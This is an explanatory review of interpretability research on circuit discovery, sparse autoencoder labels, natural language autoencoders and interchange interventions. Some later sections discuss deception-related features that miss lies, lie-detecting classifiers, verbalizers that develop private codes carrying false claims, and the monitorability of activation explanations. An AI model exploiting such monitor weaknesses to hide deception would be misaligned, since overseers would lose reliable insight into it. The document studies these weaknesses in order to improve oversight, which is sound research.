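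These experiments show by counterexample that passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. They can't show how many explanations would pass in a language model. There may be fewer than for XOR, which has only four possible inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail, whereas a task in English has a great many. There may also be more, because a language model has vastly more subsets of components to choose from, too many to check.

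### What a faithfulness score depends on

Researchers who study transformers usually search for one circuit and then measure its faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything else. The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Ann". Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and reported that it recovered 87% of the difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one.

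Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes to the procedure. The score rose substantially when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. With ablations specific to token positions, as the original circuit requires, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they ablated at every token position or when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of averages.

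The percentage also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives the lower result for their circuit. The percentages also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

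Some of these choices change the question a researcher is asking. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of training, so its algorithm is known. The transformer computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. It uses one of its connections only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so a circuit defined by zero ablation must include the connection. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, so a circuit defined that way can leave it out.

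Both circuits are correct, but they were found with ablations that test for different things. For IOI, zero ablation tests for everything GPT-2 needs to complete the sentence, including whatever makes it produce a name at all, while mean ablation tests only for what determines which name it produces. Some apparent conflicts between circuits therefore disappear once researchers specify the exact task and ablation.

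The choice can also affect whether a label seems justified. Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions, so an analyst might well have labelled the selected neurons "capital cities".

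But replacing these neurons' values with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the values barely changed from one question to the next. The model depends on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carries information about any particular capital. Comparing them with random neurons could not have revealed this, since that comparison shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than most.

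### How much the data and settings matter

Even with a fixed ablation method, a different sample of prompts can produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes circuit discovery as statistical estimation. A researcher measures how much each connection affects the output on a sample of prompts, then uses the averages to decide which connections to keep. Small changes in the sample can add or remove connections near the cut-off.

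The effect of a connection in GPT-2 small, calculated exactly on each prompt, had a standard deviation across prompts that was often close to half its mean. Exact calculation is too slow for most purposes, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. The standard deviation of these estimates was often larger than their mean.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new data sets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out. They searched for a circuit in each data set and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. At that value, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an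 average of 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it averages more than 0.8 under resampling.

The search settings could matter much more. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. Two versions of the method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections, and the circuits shared only three of them. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so their error rates give no reason to prefer one over the other.

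Some overlaps for IOI were just as low, but they are weaker evidence of rival explanations because every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Different searches could easily find different circuits that match the model this poorly.

Some of the instability may also be estimation error, which more prompts or more exact measurements could reduce. Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

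### Different circuits, perhaps the same mechanism

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits that perform the same task. They found a set of connections in GPT-2 that performs IOI when all other connections are set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about half as many. For eight other tasks, the index was between 0.05 and 0.11.

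Another of Chen and colleagues' measurements is evidence against GPT-2 having two independent mechanisms for IOI. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the model then prefers the right name only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are very important, or the second circuit doesn't work properly when the rest of the network is active.

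Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them alone did so 86.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues doubt that these three are essential, because they found accurate circuits without them after splitting the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. On all the sentences together, circuits without the three averaged 52%, so whether the three are essential depends on whether IOI is one task or two.

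Requiring a circuit only to prefer one of two names is a loose criterion, and stricter criteria allow less variation between circuits. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method that optimised only for the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When the circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest index was 0.34.

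Low overlap between circuits doesn't show that they compute different things. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task on five Pythia models. The model reads a series of unrelated words, sees the first five again, and has to produce the word that followed them the first time. For each model, the team ran three circuit searches on words from each of four frequency ranges and three on a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits in total.

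Circuits for rare and common words differed, and those for rare words were larger in most of the models. This difference does not show that the models copy rare words by a special mechanism, because repeated searches within one frequency range produced circuits that differed almost as much. Connections that appeared for only one range improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81–97% as much as on that range. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

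The same tests detected a real difference in small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and their method showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. For the copying task, the tests could still have missed small differences, differences between token positions, or differences between features inside a component.

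The result also depended on keeping only the connections the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In these experiments, doing so raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid what the selected connections contributed.

Yavuz's second experiment gives a simpler reason why several groups of neurons can have the same effect. It used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model was asked only for the country. In most cases, the model then preferred "France" to "Paris". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B, there were two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed the preferred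 answer.

The neurons' effects roughly added up, which may explain much of this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Paris" by 1. If the preference starts at 5, any six neurons reverse it, so two separate groups of six both work. If it starts at 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight out of 12 must overlap. Yavuz did find more separate groups when the model was less confident, though the study was small and the confidence cut-off was chosen after seeing some of the data. When effects add up like this, the groups may be interchangeable parts of one spread-out signal instead of two mechanisms.

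How specific a circuit is to its task also depends on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of neurons. The larger components recurred across examples of a task, but ablating a circuit made of them damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the circuit's own task. The neurons were much more specific to their task, but only a small fraction of them recurred from one example to the next. A label such as "the IOI circuit" can therefore be too narrow for a circuit of large components, which may also affect other tasks, and too broad for a circuit of neurons, which may apply to only some examples of the task.

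### Testing whether two interpretations are equivalent

Méloux and colleagues suggest using stricter criteria, or giving up uniqueness where researchers only need to predict or control a model. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead propose checking whether two models use the same algorithm, without first specifying that algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

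By this definition, the two formulas for XOR are not equivalent, even though the made-up network can represent both. A network with only h1 and h2 can represent "at least one" and "both" but not "only A", because each neuron has the same value on (1, 0) as on (0, 1).

Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation:

1. They find each model's circuit for the task and create variants of the model by changing components outside the circuit. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
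2. They record the activations of the models and variants on the same inputs. To compare two networks, they measure how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one into those of the other.
3. For each of the two models, they check whether it is closer to another variant of itself than to the other model.
4. They repeat this many times and calculate a score called congruity, 1 − |s − 1|, where s is the average number of the two checks in which a model is closer to its own variant.

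If the models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant in about half the checks, so s and congruity are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they made 100 transformers with different weights and architectures. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting transformers. It averaged 0.43 between transformers with different sorting algorithms, so the score can also reflect partial similarity.

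They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI, for which earlier studies had reported different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family share training data and a tokenizer, which could also make their activations more alike. A few pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

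The theory behind the method has a similar limit. Sun and Toneva prove that two interpretations must be close if the models' activations are similar. The guarantee weakens as the interpretations become more abstract, because an abstract interpretation has many dissimilar implementations. The guarantee also requires restrictions on the alignment maps, since sufficiently flexible maps can match almost any network to any algorithm.

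In practice, the method also depends on circuit discovery. If the search leaves out a component that matters, changing that component may create a variant with a different algorithm. A high score also doesn't determine what the label should be. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B, which is about 17 times as large, but they would still have to choose between the explanations that fit the smaller model.

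## How labels are written, scored and checked against random controls

People can't label tens of thousands of dictionary features by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels and score them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, follow a typical procedure:

1. They run a large body of text through the network and its SAE, and record where each feature is active.
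2. For each feature, they collect up to 15 of the passages that activate it most.
3. They show these passages to the language model GPT-4o-mini, which writes a short description, such as "math expressions".
4. They put together a test set of 100 passages. Half activate the feature, at varying strengths, and half are random passages that don't.
5. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini reads the description and predicts which passages activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

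*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to score a label. In simulation, the language model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. This takes a lot of compute. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing tests location more strictly than a test on whole passages, where a label for the topic might score well even if the feature responds to a single word.

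All these scores depend on which passages are in the test. Take a made-up feature with the label "days of the week" and 10,000 passages:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage mentions a day | 100 | 10 |
| Passage doesn't mention a day | 300 | 9,590 |

The feature is active in 100 of the 110 passages that mention a day of the week, so the label's precision is 91%. But the feature is active in 400 passages in total, so the label's recall, the share of activations it accounts for, is 25%. If days of the week cause the strongest activations, every passage given to the labelling model will mention a day, and the model will have no evidence of the other 300.

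The label's score depends on which passages are used to test it. Over all 10,000 passages, its predictions are 97% correct, but predicting "inactive" every time would be 96% correct. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, its predictions would be about 62% correct if the active passages were chosen at random, and nearly all correct if they were only the most strongly active ones.

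Feature absorption, as with "starts with S" and "short", causes the opposite error and lowers a label's precision.

### Early labels for neurons

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading the strongest examples can be. They read the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of a song, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Across four collections of text, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

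They also had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but only 14% of the sets of random sentences. So finding a clear pattern in a neuron's sentences was not evidence that the neuron was a special unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the arrangement of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Each data set also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of sentences lies furthest along the same direction in each. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets.

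In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each label by simulation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They measured how often words that fit a label activated its neuron in new sentences (average precision 0.64), and how often the label covered other text that activated the neuron (average recall 0.50). One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

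The high scores came from tests that each used only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones will include it, so the label will usually get a perfect score.

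Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identified neurons that affect the output. For instance, they had GPT-2 XL complete sentences about numbers or capital cities, and replaced some neurons' values with the values those neurons took on another input. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so the layer contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels did not reliably identify them. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the output as predicted, so a label might describe a neuron's activity correctly and still fail this test.

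These results don't apply directly to current labels. Researchers now mostly label SAE features, and the cheaper scoring methods allow larger tests that include both weak and strong activations, which makes low recall easier to detect. But if the inactive passages are still a random sample, as in Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, near misses such as "2001" will still be rare. And if the test passages come from the same collection as the ones used to write the label, the test can't detect the problem with neuron 221.

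### What activates a feature and what it does

A good score on any of these tests supports only a claim about when the feature is active, which depends on the feature's row of the encoder. The feature's effect on the output depends on its column of the dictionary and on how later layers process it.

The base64 feature for digits makes another digit less likely to come next. Its label correctly describes the input that activates the feature, but someone who amplified the feature to get more digits would probably get fewer.

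### Features of untrained networks

If labels describe what a network learned, labels for a network that has learned nothing should not be equally good. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each normal model, on the same model before training, and on versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with random noise, which they drew again every time the token appeared.

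Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE, and the labels were scored by fuzzing. Labels for the random networks scored much closer to those for the trained networks than to those for the noise control, which scored near chance. The gap between random and trained networks was smallest in the larger models. In Pythia-70M, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model.

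A random network still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". The noise control removes this regularity, and the labels no longer predict when features are active.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the network passes on the sparse structure of language. If the inputs have the form x = Dz, with a sparse code z, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the code just as sparse. They also found some evidence in toy models that random networks with nonlinear layers can make the data look sparser.

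But the random networks' features were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models this spread grew from layer to layer, while in the random ones most features remained active on only one or a few tokens. Some features of the trained models were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, as one would expect if they represent something more abstract than a word.

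Labels can also make a simple feature sound abstract. In one random network, a feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder, which holds the dictionary directions, at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. In a third, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, each dictionary direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

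They compared these with ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives averages over three random seeds for layer 12, using a variant of the TopK SAE with 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active per token. "One-feature classification" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature most related to a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. "Causal editing" changes feature values, for example by giving some features on "Paris" the values they have on "Tokyo". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at preserving the others.

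| Version | Variance explained | One-feature classification | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The automatic labels scored an average of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

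Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match the trained ones, but this depends on choosing the best frozen version for each measure. The label scores distinguished the frozen encoder from the trained SAE. That makes sense, because the encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what the label describes. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so good label scores for that version don't show that random patterns of activity are easy to label.

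An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would preserve every other fact. The frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is about 0.05 above that baseline, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is about 0.22 above it. Across two models, three layers and two kinds of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing, 21 of 30 on classification and all 30 on variance explained. Each version had only three seeds, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

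The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest competitor, but it isn't very random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point r, so training can move it to 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. This can give it a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature of the network, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to r from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity with a feature from about 0.6 to about 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

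The dictionary directions in ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their initial values. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues followed, the variance explained reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against 0.86 at the end, while most directions had barely moved. If many directions never move far, that would help explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different features.

Synthetic data allows a more direct test because the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions, some active much more often than others. All four kinds of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all among the most often active. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

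These controls show that a high average score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found units the network learned. The individual labels can still be correct, since the "papers" feature of an untrained network really is active on "papers". The controls also don't show that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both present their results as criticisms of the measurements. A researcher who reports a score of 0.90 should therefore also report the score of a random control. Some researchers ask for formal tests against such null hypotheses as well.

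### Features labelled "reasoning"

A single label can also fail because the concept it names usually occurs with particular words. Several studies looked for reasoning features by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem, and picking the features whose activity differed most. But reasoning text also contains more words like "wait" and "let's", so this method can pick features that respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

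Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* why an SAE might favour words such as "wait" over the reasoning that accompanies them. Suppose an activation contains a fixed amount of one "wait" direction, plus a part that varies with the reasoning and is spread over many other directions. If the dictionary directions are perpendicular, the usual sparsity penalty shrinks each entry of the code by λ/2 and sets entries smaller than that to zero. Let λ/2 be 0.3 and the "wait" entry be 1, and let the varied part also have a typical length of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. The "wait" entry drops to 0.7. The other entries are typically about 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero, although together they were as large as the "wait" part.

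Ma and colleagues tested real features by taking the 100 that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words or short phrases most associated with each feature. This made between 45% and 90% of the features more active. That range includes small effects and is based on the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations for which they report the main results, 23–66% of features showed a large effect.

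Gemini 3 Pro helped test 248 of the remaining features by guessing what each one responded to and then writing counterexamples. Some were passages that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the feature, and others were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but barely activated it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

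The standard is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a feature that tracked reasoning fairly well but not perfectly could fail. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single feature would pass.

Their steering experiment was small and provides little evidence about the labels. Amplifying each of the top three features in Gemma 3 12B left accuracy on a mathematics competition unchanged for one feature and lowered it for the other two. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 38% to 33%, 20% or 14%, depending on the feature. The features clearly affect the output, but amplifying them could lower accuracy just by filling the text with phrases like "let's break down", without changing any reasoning mechanism.

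### Features labelled "deception"

Labels for deception raise a similar doubt. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists transcoder features related to deception. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. None of the ten most frequent features has a label that mentions lying or deception. Their labels include "Negation and inability" (91 of 100 cases), "hide / hidden" (78) and "data privacy" (63). Many of the less frequent features are labelled simply "secret". Several of these features might well activate when a model honestly refuses to reveal a password, so their presence in deceptive text would be informative only if they were much rarer in honest text about secrets.

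This could explain why the features labelled "deception" missed most of the lies in the game transcripts described earlier, while one for secrecy responded. The network may still have information about deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares classifiers that detect lies from Gemma 2 27B's activations with classifiers that use the SAE's features for the same layer. The SAE versions generally did about as well or slightly worse. Taken together, the SAE's features therefore preserve much of what distinguishes lies from honest answers, even if the feature with the most promising label doesn't.

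### Explanations in sentences

A short label may be too crude to describe what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) replaces the dictionary and its labels with English text. The method trains two language models together, a verbalizer that turns an activation into a description and a reconstructor that turns the description back into an activation. The verbalizer's reward rises with the accuracy of the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions also became more informative during training.

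Reconstruction doesn't determine a unique set of descriptions, just as it doesn't determine a unique dictionary. If the verbalizer swaps "lamp" and "mirror" in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back, the reconstruction is unchanged, as it is when we multiply a dictionary by M and its code by M⁻¹. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the training includes a safeguard against descriptions that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand. A readable description can still be false, though, and the reward doesn't penalise false details that the reconstructor ignores.

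Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found both problems. The first test used a published verbalizer for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing a description also did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score depends mainly on the description's general topic.

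A claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction, so the other 98% of the claims weren't necessarily false. The 2% is also a lower bound, because in a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general topic, so the verbalizer may be filling in plausible details that the activation doesn't contain.

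Dingeto's second test used small models and template texts, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in which false wording helped the reconstruction. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

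*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on 40 conversations in which the true description of an activation scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims falsified only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore identify an activation almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether any particular claim in it is true.

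Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. The usual reward depends on the error of a single best guess at the activation. Chen proposes a reward based on how likely the true activation is, given the description. Suppose one description fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess is (0, 0) in both cases, with the same error, so the usual reward is the same for both descriptions. A reward based on the whole distribution can distinguish them. In three families of models, this reward kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

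Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction had raised its score without making more of its claims matter, so Dingeto instead changes the network under study. The method, RECAP, trains the network so that simple classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. In the small models, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, verbalizers got the facts right only 44–46% of the time, but a separate classifier could check their claims. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the classifier still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time. Without RECAP, it did no better than chance. The method covers only facts that the developers choose before training, and it can't help explain an existing network.

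## Testing a label by intervening on the network

A label can predict a component's activity perfectly even if that activity has no effect on the network's output. Suppose someone adds a neuron to a language model that takes the value −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but has no outgoing connections. The label "feminine subject" would predict the neuron's activity perfectly, but changing the neuron's value would not change any output.

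In ordinary text, a component's value varies together with many other things, including other components that may be the actual cause of the output. In an intervention, the researcher changes one component while keeping the input and everything computed earlier the same, so any change in the output must come through that component. Interventions are therefore stronger evidence than correlations for claims about what a component does.

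An intervention shows how an altered network behaves. A patch can put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the output may then change through a pathway that normally carries no information.

### Distributed alignment search

The simplest interchange interventions swap the values of whole neurons, which fails if a variable is spread over many neurons that also do other things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes such a case. A small network receives two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs match, meaning both contain equal objects or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm computes a "same or different" variable for each pair and then compares the two. No set of neurons in the network behaved like these variables, but some coordinates did after a rotation of the activation space.

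Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and other colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such rotations by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the procedure:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with a variable, such as N for the subject's number. They also choose a place in the network and the number of dimensions, k, that N should occupy there.
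2. An alignment map rotates the activation at that place. The first k coordinates after the rotation stand for N.
3. The network runs on two inputs, called the base and the source. The first k rotated coordinates of the source replace those of the base. The map then reverses the rotation, and the network continues from the altered activation.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap. The network's own weights don't change.
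5. The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs of inputs that the training did not use.

With k = 1, the search is for a single unit vector v. The swap changes the base activation b to b + (v·s − v·b)v, where s is the source activation, and leaves the part of b perpendicular to v unchanged. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), b be (1, 2) and s be (5, 0). The component along v is 2.2 for b and 3 for s, so the swap adds 0.8v to b and gives (1.48, 2.64).

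DAS selects a direction because swapping along it changes the output as intended, so a large effect is weaker evidence for the label than it would be if the direction had been chosen in advance. Testing on new pairs helps detect a direction that fits only the training pairs, but not one that works on every pair through a route the network normally leaves unused. More than one explanation can also score highly, as the 159 perfect mappings in the small XOR network showed.

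### A misleading direction in three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* to show how such a route can arise. For an input x, its three hidden neurons have the values h = x(1, 0, 1), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x.

- Neuron 1 equals x but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction *causally disconnected*.
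- Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it *dormant*.
- Neuron 3 carries x to the output.

Now suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source. Their components along the direction differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the input had changed from 1 to 5. For any base input x and source input x′, the patched values are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so the output is x′.

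Patching neuron 1, neuron 2 or both in full leaves the output at 1. Patching the direction changes the output because neuron 1 differs between the inputs and neuron 2 affects the output, although the network never connects the two. A researcher who saw only the results of patching the direction would probably label it "x".

Adding a disconnected direction to a steering vector has no effect, so many steering vectors can be equivalent. Such a direction can affect the result of patching, because the strength of the patch depends on the activations, including their disconnected part, rather than being set by the researcher as it is in steering.

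MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but passes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues therefore propose splitting a direction into its disconnected part and the rest, and patching along the rest alone. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch probably relied on a dormant route.

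### Name position in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They used the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a sentence repeats one of two names and the model has to predict the other. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for this task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the other name and copy it. Wang and colleagues found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads.

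Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on that MLP's neurons and on the residual stream just after it, and patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The unpatched model favours the right name by a factor of about 33. In the table, "score gap closed" is the percentage by which a patch reduces the difference between the two names' scores. If it is above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average. "Answers changed" is how often the patched model predicts the wrong name.

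| What the patch replaces | Score gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP closes almost half the gap, although replacing the whole MLP closes none of it. The same happened with (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the tiny network. Removing the disconnected part of each direction takes away most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. DAS therefore found a misleading direction in the MLP and a much better-supported one in the residual stream immediately after it.

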